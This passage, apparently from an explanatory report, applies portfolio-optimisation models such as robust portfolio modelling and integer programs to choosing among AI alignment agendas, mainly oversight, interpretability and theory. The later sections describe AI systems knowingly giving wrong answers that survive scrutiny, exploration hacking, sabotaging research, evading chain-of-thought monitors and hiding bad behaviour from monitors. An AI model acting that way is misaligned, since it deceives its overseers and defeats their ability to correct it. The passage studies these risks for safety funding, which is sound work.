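| 10 | B and C; A and D | None | A, B, C, D |
| 11 | A and B | A, B | None |
| 14 | B, C and D | B, C, D | None |
| 15 | A, B and D | A, B, D | None |

At a budget of 11, projects A and B are together worth 21.5, more than A and D can be worth even with the full synergy. A funder who can raise one more unit of budget therefore no longer needs to investigate the synergy.

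The core index is not a probability. If the synergy could be anywhere from 0 to 100, A and D would be the better pair over almost the whole range, but each would still have an index of ½ because two portfolios would remain non-dominated.

Wide ranges can also leave too many projects undecided. Fliedner and Liesiö (2016), in *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection*, warn that the method's recommendations may be too conservative because it considers every possible combination of values. They let the funder limit how many project scores can differ from their most likely values at once. Suppose there is no synergy, but each of the four values may be up to 10% too high or too low. If all four can be wrong together, A and D could be worth 18.7 while B and C are worth only 16.65. If only one can be wrong, B and C are always better, even in the closest case, where A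 is worth 13.2 instead of 12 and A and D are worth 18.2 against 18.5. But the funder needs a reason to believe the errors will not coincide, and an expert who is too optimistic about one project may well be too optimistic about several.

Robust portfolio modelling avoids some of the difficulties that BMW's engineers had. A telecommunications company used it to plan its product portfolio. Staff rated the products by email, and the model used ranges of scores that covered their different opinions. The people responsible for the product lines then used the core indexes in a workshop to choose the final portfolio. Liesiö reports that participants without a strong mathematical background readily understood the model, and that the indexes left room for their own judgement. Other users include the Finnish Road Administration, which applied the method to bridge maintenance. The evidence comes mostly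 from the method's developers, who describe how well it supported a decision, not whether the chosen projects turned out better. In 2008 Liesiö called for case studies to test the version with project interactions in practice.

### Are near-ties harmless?

One could reply to BMW's engineers that an unstable portfolio does little harm. If a small change in an estimate replaces one portfolio with another, the two must have been worth nearly the same, so choosing the wrong one loses little value.

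The four-project example partly supports this. If the synergy is really 1.6, a funder who chooses B and C loses only 0.1. Even at 3, the top of the range, she loses 1.5 out of a possible 20. If every value from 0 to 3 is equally likely, both pairs are worth 18.5 on average. Learning the exact synergy before choosing would raise her average to 18.875, so she should pay at most 0.375 to find out.

But the loss is small only because the range is narrow. If the synergy could be as high as 10, A and D could be worth 27, and choosing B and C instead would lose 8.5.

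Portfolios with equal estimated values can also differ in true value. Suppose two portfolios are both estimated at 18.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The funder has no reason to prefer either, but if she could learn the true values before choosing, she would gain about 1.7 on average, or 9% of the estimated value. A near-tie can therefore be a good reason to investigate further.

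The reply also assumes that the model's structure is right, and a missed prerequisite can change a portfolio's value by more than a small error in an estimate would. Suppose B needs D and nobody noticed. B and C would then be worth only 9 together, because B would produce nothing, while A and D would still be worth 17. Choosing B and C would lose 8, although the two portfolios' estimated values differed by only 1.5.

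Finally, switching projects may waste work already done. If the funder has started B and C, and stopping them would waste work worth 1, the synergy has to exceed 2.5 before she should change to A and D. She can include this loss in the model so that a small revision to an estimate does not overturn last year's decisions.

A funder can check for near-ties by asking for several good portfolios instead of one. After the program finds B and C, she adds a constraint that rules out exactly that combination:

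x_B + x_C − x_A − x_D ≤ 1

She then solves the problem again. Without synergy, the next portfolio is A and D, worth 17, followed by B and D, worth 14.5. People who know the projects can then check the first two portfolios for missing prerequisites and explain why they prefer one. BMW's engineers could not apply this kind of judgement to a single unexplained answer.

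## How would such a model treat complementary alignment agendas?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find ways to check whether they do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to deal with systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper calls a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

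Oversight research looks for ways to judge AI work that is too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Interpretability research tries to work out what a system is computing internally. More theoretical agendas include agent foundations (roughly, the mathematics of goal-directed systems) and formal methods. Shah and colleagues regard these as longer-term bets that could make systems safer.

A funder could treat each agenda as one large project and apply the models in the earlier sections directly. But she would first need to know how the agendas depend on one another.

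### Which agendas need one another?

Shah and colleagues describe training an aligned system as a sequence of steps. Developers obtain a reliable signal about which outputs are good, use it to train the system, and then look for unusual situations in which the system might still behave badly. Both later steps use the signal, so oversight, which provides it, is a prerequisite for them.

Shah and colleagues call interpretability an enabler because it could improve other methods, for instance by giving an overseer information about how the system reached its answer. A model would represent this as a bonus for funding both interpretability and oversight, since oversight can go ahead without interpretability. They say interpretability was still too immature for such uses. They also say that some methods benefit from, and may require, systems that keep track of their own uncertainty, so the funder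 would have to choose between modeling this link as a bonus and modeling it as a prerequisite constraint.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe tighter dependencies. In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would train the system through debate, in which two copies argue about an answer, a judge decides between them, and training rewards them accordingly. The developer would have to defend four claims:

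- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- That share stays small once the system is in use.
- The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The argument depends on all four. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding up, the whole argument would have only about a 41% chance.

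Interpretability is relevant to the first claim. A system might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, a problem known as exploration hacking. The developer therefore needs evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that it will require new techniques for examining a system's internals. The evidence is much more useful if the rewards are right, because thorough exploration may not improve a system that learns from bad rewards. The two lines of research are therefore complements.

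Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for getting this evidence, and only some of them use interpretability. If any one of the six were enough, the constraint would be x_debate ≤ x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆, which is much weaker than requiring all six.

The same two agendas can also be substitutes. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with independent ones, including arguments based on a system's internals, so that the overall case may be decent even if each argument has flaws. Interpretability would then be a backup for debate as well as an input to it. A single synergy term for the pair would combine these two effects, so a funder should list the two uses of interpretability as separate projects if they require different work.

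OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines from September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

The safeguards in such a list are substitutes rather than complements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that multiple layers reduce dependence on any single one, because others can help if one fails. If each of two independent layers stops 90% of dangerous actions, both together stop 99%, so the second adds only 9 percentage points.

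Some safeguards can also weaken others. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, in case the model learns to evade the monitors that read it. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that training a system on a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping. A funder who supports a training method and a monitoring method should therefore check whether the first makes the second less effective.

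### Scoring agendas one at a time

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) took the more familiar approach of rating research areas separately. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they had 53 specialists rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research on importance and tractability, with each specialist rating only some of the areas. IAPS's web summary, *Expert Survey*, presents the resulting ranking as a guide to strategic investment.

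Rating every pair as well would have added 5,460 items, so leaving the pairs out is understandable. But an expert's rating of oversight may depend on how she expects interpretability to go. If one expert assumes interpretability will succeed anyway and another assumes it will stall, they may rate oversight very differently even though they agree about oversight itself.

A brief search found no published optimisation model for choosing among alignment agendas. The closest formal work it found was *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which models the funding of alignment research but does not select projects. The example below and all its numbers are therefore invented.

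### Oversight, interpretability and theory

A funder has a budget of 10 and three agendas to choose from: oversight (S), interpretability (I) and theory (T). Each costs 5 and yields nothing if she funds only part of it. Her goal, a reliable way to align advanced AI systems, is worth 100. She reaches it if S and I both succeed, or if T succeeds. S and I each have a 0.5 chance of success, T has a 0.2 chance, and the three outcomes are independent.

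| Portfolio | Cost | Chance of reaching the goal | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S alone, or I alone | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| T alone | 5 | 0.2 | 20 |
| S and T, or I and T | 10 | 0.2 | 20 |
| S and I | 10 | 0.25 | 25 |
| S, I and T | 15 | 0.4 | 40 |

With a budget of 10, she should fund S and I. An equal split among the three agendas, which looks like the most diversified portfolio, would be worth 0 because each agenda would get only 3⅓ and fail.

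To write this as an integer program, let y equal 1 if she funds both S and I, and let w equal 1 if she funds all three:

maximise 25y + 20x_T − 5w

subject to 5x_S + 5x_I + 5x_T ≤ 10

y ≤ x_S, y ≤ x_I, w ≥ y + x_T − 1, w ≥ 0, with x_S, x_I and x_T equal to 0 or 1

The term −5w corrects for double counting, because there is a 5% chance that both routes reach the goal and she gains nothing from reaching it twice.

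The linear relaxation gives a misleading value of 30 by funding all of T and half each of S and I. Half an agenda yields nothing, and dropping the two halves leaves only T, worth 20. With a single budget, the relaxation never required more than one fractional project when projects did not interact, but here it produces two.

Scoring each project separately also fails. S and I are each worth 0 alone, so the greedy rule picks T first and ends with a portfolio worth 20. If the funder instead scores S and I each on the assumption that the other is funded, both score 25. She then picks the right pair at a budget of 10, though she expects it to be worth 50. At a budget of 5, she picks S or I alone and gets nothing. If she splits the 25 equally, S and I score 12.5 each, and she picks T first again. No set of separate scores works for both budgets, because T is the best choice at 5 but is not in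 the best pair at 10.

The first 5 of a funder's budget adds 20 in value, the next 5 adds only 5, and the third 5 adds 15. A funder with 10 therefore gains more by finding another 5 than by choosing the right pair.

Her choice with a budget of 10 is also sensitive to her estimates. If S and I each have a 0.4 chance of success instead of 0.5, the pair is worth 16 and T is better. The pair wins only if their common chance of success exceeds about 0.447, the square root of 0.2. Probably no one can reliably distinguish 0.4 from 0.5 for research that hasn't been done yet. A modest correlation could make the pair better again, since at 0.4 each and a correlation of 0.2 it would be worth 20.8. With a budget of 15, the best portfolio in every case is all three agendas.

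### Two funders with the same goal

The problem changes if two funders have 5 each and choose separately. Both value the goal at 100, and for now a second payment to the same agenda adds nothing. The table gives the expected value for every combination of choices.

| | Second funder chooses S | Second funder chooses I | Second funder chooses T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First funder chooses S | 0 | 25 | 20 |
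| First funder chooses I | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| First funder chooses T | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If both choose T, they get 20, and half of their money is wasted. Neither can improve on this by switching alone, because S and I are useless without each other. T is also the safe choice, since it guarantees 20 whatever the other funder does. If both happen to switch to S, they get nothing.

They have one way out. One funder can move from T to S without losing anything, as long as the other stays with T. The other can then raise the value to 25 by moving to I. This works only if the second payment to T adds nothing. If it raised T's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.22, the first funder to leave would lose 2 until the other moved to I.

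A public commitment can help. If one funder irrevocably commits her money to S, the other can get 25 by choosing I or 20 by choosing T, so he should choose I. This works only if they agree on the estimates. If he thinks that S and I have a 0.4 chance each, he will stay with T, and her money will achieve nothing. She could avoid this risk by pledging to fund S only if somebody else funds I.

They could also pool their money, which makes the problem the same as that of a single funder with a budget of 10. There is some precedent for this, as OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which supports independent alignment research. But a common fund solves the coordination problem only if its managers consider the agendas together. If they score each proposal separately and rank them, they will choose T, just as the two funders did.

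### Agendas made of many projects

A critic could object that an agenda is not a single project. Scalable oversight, for example, includes debate and several alternatives, and a funder can support some of these without the others. Buhl and colleagues also consider incremental progress possible and valuable, which seems to contradict the assumption that a partly funded agenda yields nothing.

To see how much this matters, divide each agenda into five projects that cost 1 each. Every oversight project adds 10 percentage points to the chance that S succeeds, and every interpretability project does the same for I. Every theory project adds 4 points to the chance that T succeeds. The fully funded agendas then have the same chances as before. With a budget of 10, some of the options are:

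| Oversight projects | Interpretability projects | Theory projects | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 20.0 |

The critic is right that the penalty for spreading money was exaggerated. A nearly equal split is now worth 23.6 instead of 0. But the agendas are still complements, since an oversight project adds nothing if the funder supports no interpretability projects, and adds 5 if she supports all five interpretability projects and no theory. The best plan still concentrates on S and I. The mixtures in the middle of the table are worse than either fully funding S and I or fully funding T and dividing the rest between the other two. The technologies that became cheaper with production had a similar pattern, with two good portfolios and a worse one between them.

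Successful research may be useful even if the funder never reaches her goal. Better oversight, for example, could improve the AI systems that people already use. Suppose success in S and success in I are each worth an additional w, whatever happens to the other agendas. S and I together are worth 25 + w, because each has a 50% chance of adding w. S and T are worth only 20 + ½w, so the separate benefits from S and I strengthen the case for funding them together.

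They can also make the greedy rule choose correctly. S alone is now worth ½w, so if w is above 40, the rule starts with S or I instead of T and then adds the other. But this requires a success in one agenda to be worth more than 40% as much as the whole goal, which is a strong assumption when that success alone doesn't achieve the goal.

### When the links are in dispute

The example assumes that oversight is useless without interpretability. Shah and colleagues make the weaker claim that interpretability could improve oversight. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* says the safety value of interpretability is openly disputed.

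Safety cases may also be an unreliable source of dependencies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases diverge significantly from the practice of safety-critical industries, which use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after development. Buhl and colleagues' four claims are likewise what a developer has to defend to show that a system is safe, but a system could be safe even if nobody could prove one of them. So a funder who cares more about making systems safe than about demonstrating their safety may face fewer prerequisites than the argument suggests.

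She can include the dispute in the model by letting q be the probability that S needs I. If S does not need I, it has a 0.5 chance of reaching the goal by itself, and I adds nothing.

| Portfolio | Value if S needs I | Value if it does not | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S and I | 25 | 50 | 50 − 25q |
| S and T | 20 | 60 | 60 − 40q |
| I and T | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The best pair is S and I if q is above two thirds, and S and T if it is below. At q = 0.9, S and I are worth 27.5 and S and T are worth 24. At q = 0.5, they are worth 37.5 and 40. So if the funder thinks oversight probably needs interpretability, but puts the probability at only 60%, she should still choose theory as the second agenda.

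S belongs to the better pair in both cases. If the experts can agree only that q lies between 0.5 and 0.9, then in robust portfolio modelling S is a core project, and I and T are borderline. She can start funding oversight immediately while she investigates whether it needs interpretability.

### Scarce researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If so, a model with only a money budget leaves out the most important limit. A constraint on the number of researchers is easy to add, and BMW's model included a similar one for its engineers.

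If S needs 6 researchers, I needs 8, T needs 4, and the funder can find only 12, the constraint is:

6x_S + 8x_I + 4x_T ≤ 12

S and I together need 14 researchers, so she can no longer choose them. The highest value she can now get is 20, by funding T with or without another agenda. Doubling her money would not help, but two more researchers would let her fund S and I and raise the value to 25. A training programme that produced two researchers would therefore be worth 5 to her, if she could pay for it without drawing on her budget of 10 and could wait for them to finish.

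Even this constraint treats researchers as interchangeable. If theorists cannot do interpretability, rejecting T does not free anyone to work on I. She then needs a separate limit for each skill, and she may have too many theorists and too few people for every other agenda.

### Results that also make AI more capable

Alignment research that also makes AI systems more capable can do harm, because dangerous systems may then arrive sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* argues that available methods cannot eliminate this effect from some of the research that funders support. It also points out that foundations, governments and AI companies share no filter for such projects. Interpretability is an awkward case, because work on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) may also help people construct them.

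Side effects are especially troublesome for complements. In the example, the benefit of S and I requires both to succeed, which happens 25% of the time. But one success is enough to cause harm, and at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If each success causes harm worth h, the expected harm is h and the pair is worth 25 − h. If T has no side effects, the funder should choose S and I only if h is below 5. Above that, she should fund T and leave the other 5 unspent, because adding S or I would only cause harm.

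She therefore only needs to know whether h exceeds a twentieth of the value of the goal, not its exact value. Even that may be difficult without an accepted way to measure these side effects. She could ask whether a project's results would help a company build a more capable system sooner, and how much sooner.

### A shared assumption

Several alignment methods assume that people can read an AI system's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Shah and colleagues list this externalised reasoning among the design choices that make good oversight more likely, and OpenAI uses it to monitor its models.

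In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that models of this class could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. This evidence came mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI saw no sign that the model hid reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and found it less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings give reason to worry about the assumption but do not show that it has already failed.

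It could also fail because of what other companies do. Fortune (2026) reported on Astra's use of looped Transformers, which repeat some of their internal computation and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

A funder can include this risk in the example if the projects in S and I both rely on written reasoning. Let a be the probability that it remains readable. The effect on her choice depends on what the experts meant when they gave S and I a 0.5 chance each:

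- If they took readable reasoning for granted, the pair is worth 25a. It is then better than T only if a is above 0.8.
- If they had already allowed for the risk, and a is 0.8, then each agenda has a 0.625 chance of success when the reasoning is readable. Both succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.625² = 0.3125, so the pair is worth about 31.

The shared assumption can therefore make the pair look worse or better than the original 25. Before adjusting the experts' estimates, the funder should ask them whether those estimates already include the chance that reasoning becomes unreadable.

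She could move the interpretability work from written reasoning to the model's internal computations, but this would help only if interpretability could then give overseers the information that the text no longer provided. If oversight still relies on written reasoning, the move does not help, because the pair needs both agendas to succeed. Shah and colleagues hope interpretability will have this use, among others, but it would require more from interpretability than the original plan did.

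Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. In the model, this work would be another project that complements S and I. If the experts assumed readability and the standard raised a from 0.7 to 0.9, the value of S and I would rise from 17.5 to 22.5, exceeding the value of T. The standard would add no value for a funder who had chosen T alone.

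### Do automated researchers make agendas divisible?

AI systems can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to propose training methods and data without making the trained model less capable in general, and they found methods that worked for all ten. Anthropic, which employs part of the team, reports that the best methods also passed tests the agents had not seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap, compared with 20% for human researchers.

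Research of this kind is highly divisible. Each attempt uses computing time and ends with a score, so a funder can pay for ten attempts or a thousand and stop when the results level off. The order of the attempts then also matters. *PrimeScientist* (2026) compares rules for dividing an automated researcher's effort among competing plans on eight general research tasks, while keeping the rest of the system the same. Its own rule earned a higher overall reward than choosing plans at random, although random choice did better on two tasks.

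But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure. The agendas in the safety case are harder to score. For example, no benchmark can confirm that a system has stopped avoiding high-reward strategies if researchers are still trying to produce the evidence needed to confirm it. Buhl and colleagues also call for a mathematical proof that a debate protocol approximates a more thorough process that would be impractical to run, and a partial proof would not establish this. Automation might make a proof easier to find, but the result would be no more divisible.

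Making research cheaper may matter more than making it divisible. When each agenda consisted of five smaller projects, the best portfolio for a budget of 10 was still worth 25. If automation instead halved the cost of S and I, the funder could afford all three agendas with the same budget, and the value would rise to 40. Automation could also relax the limit on researchers. Wen and colleagues report that their AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open oversight problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

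It may also create a new dependency. Buhl and colleagues suggest that oversight methods could become part of automated alignment research, and that a better understanding of alignment would help people evaluate the solutions AI systems produce. If the funder cannot trust automated work on interpretability or theory until oversight has succeeded, the cheaper versions of I and T require S. She would then have to pay for S first and keep enough money to fund I and T at the old prices if S failed.
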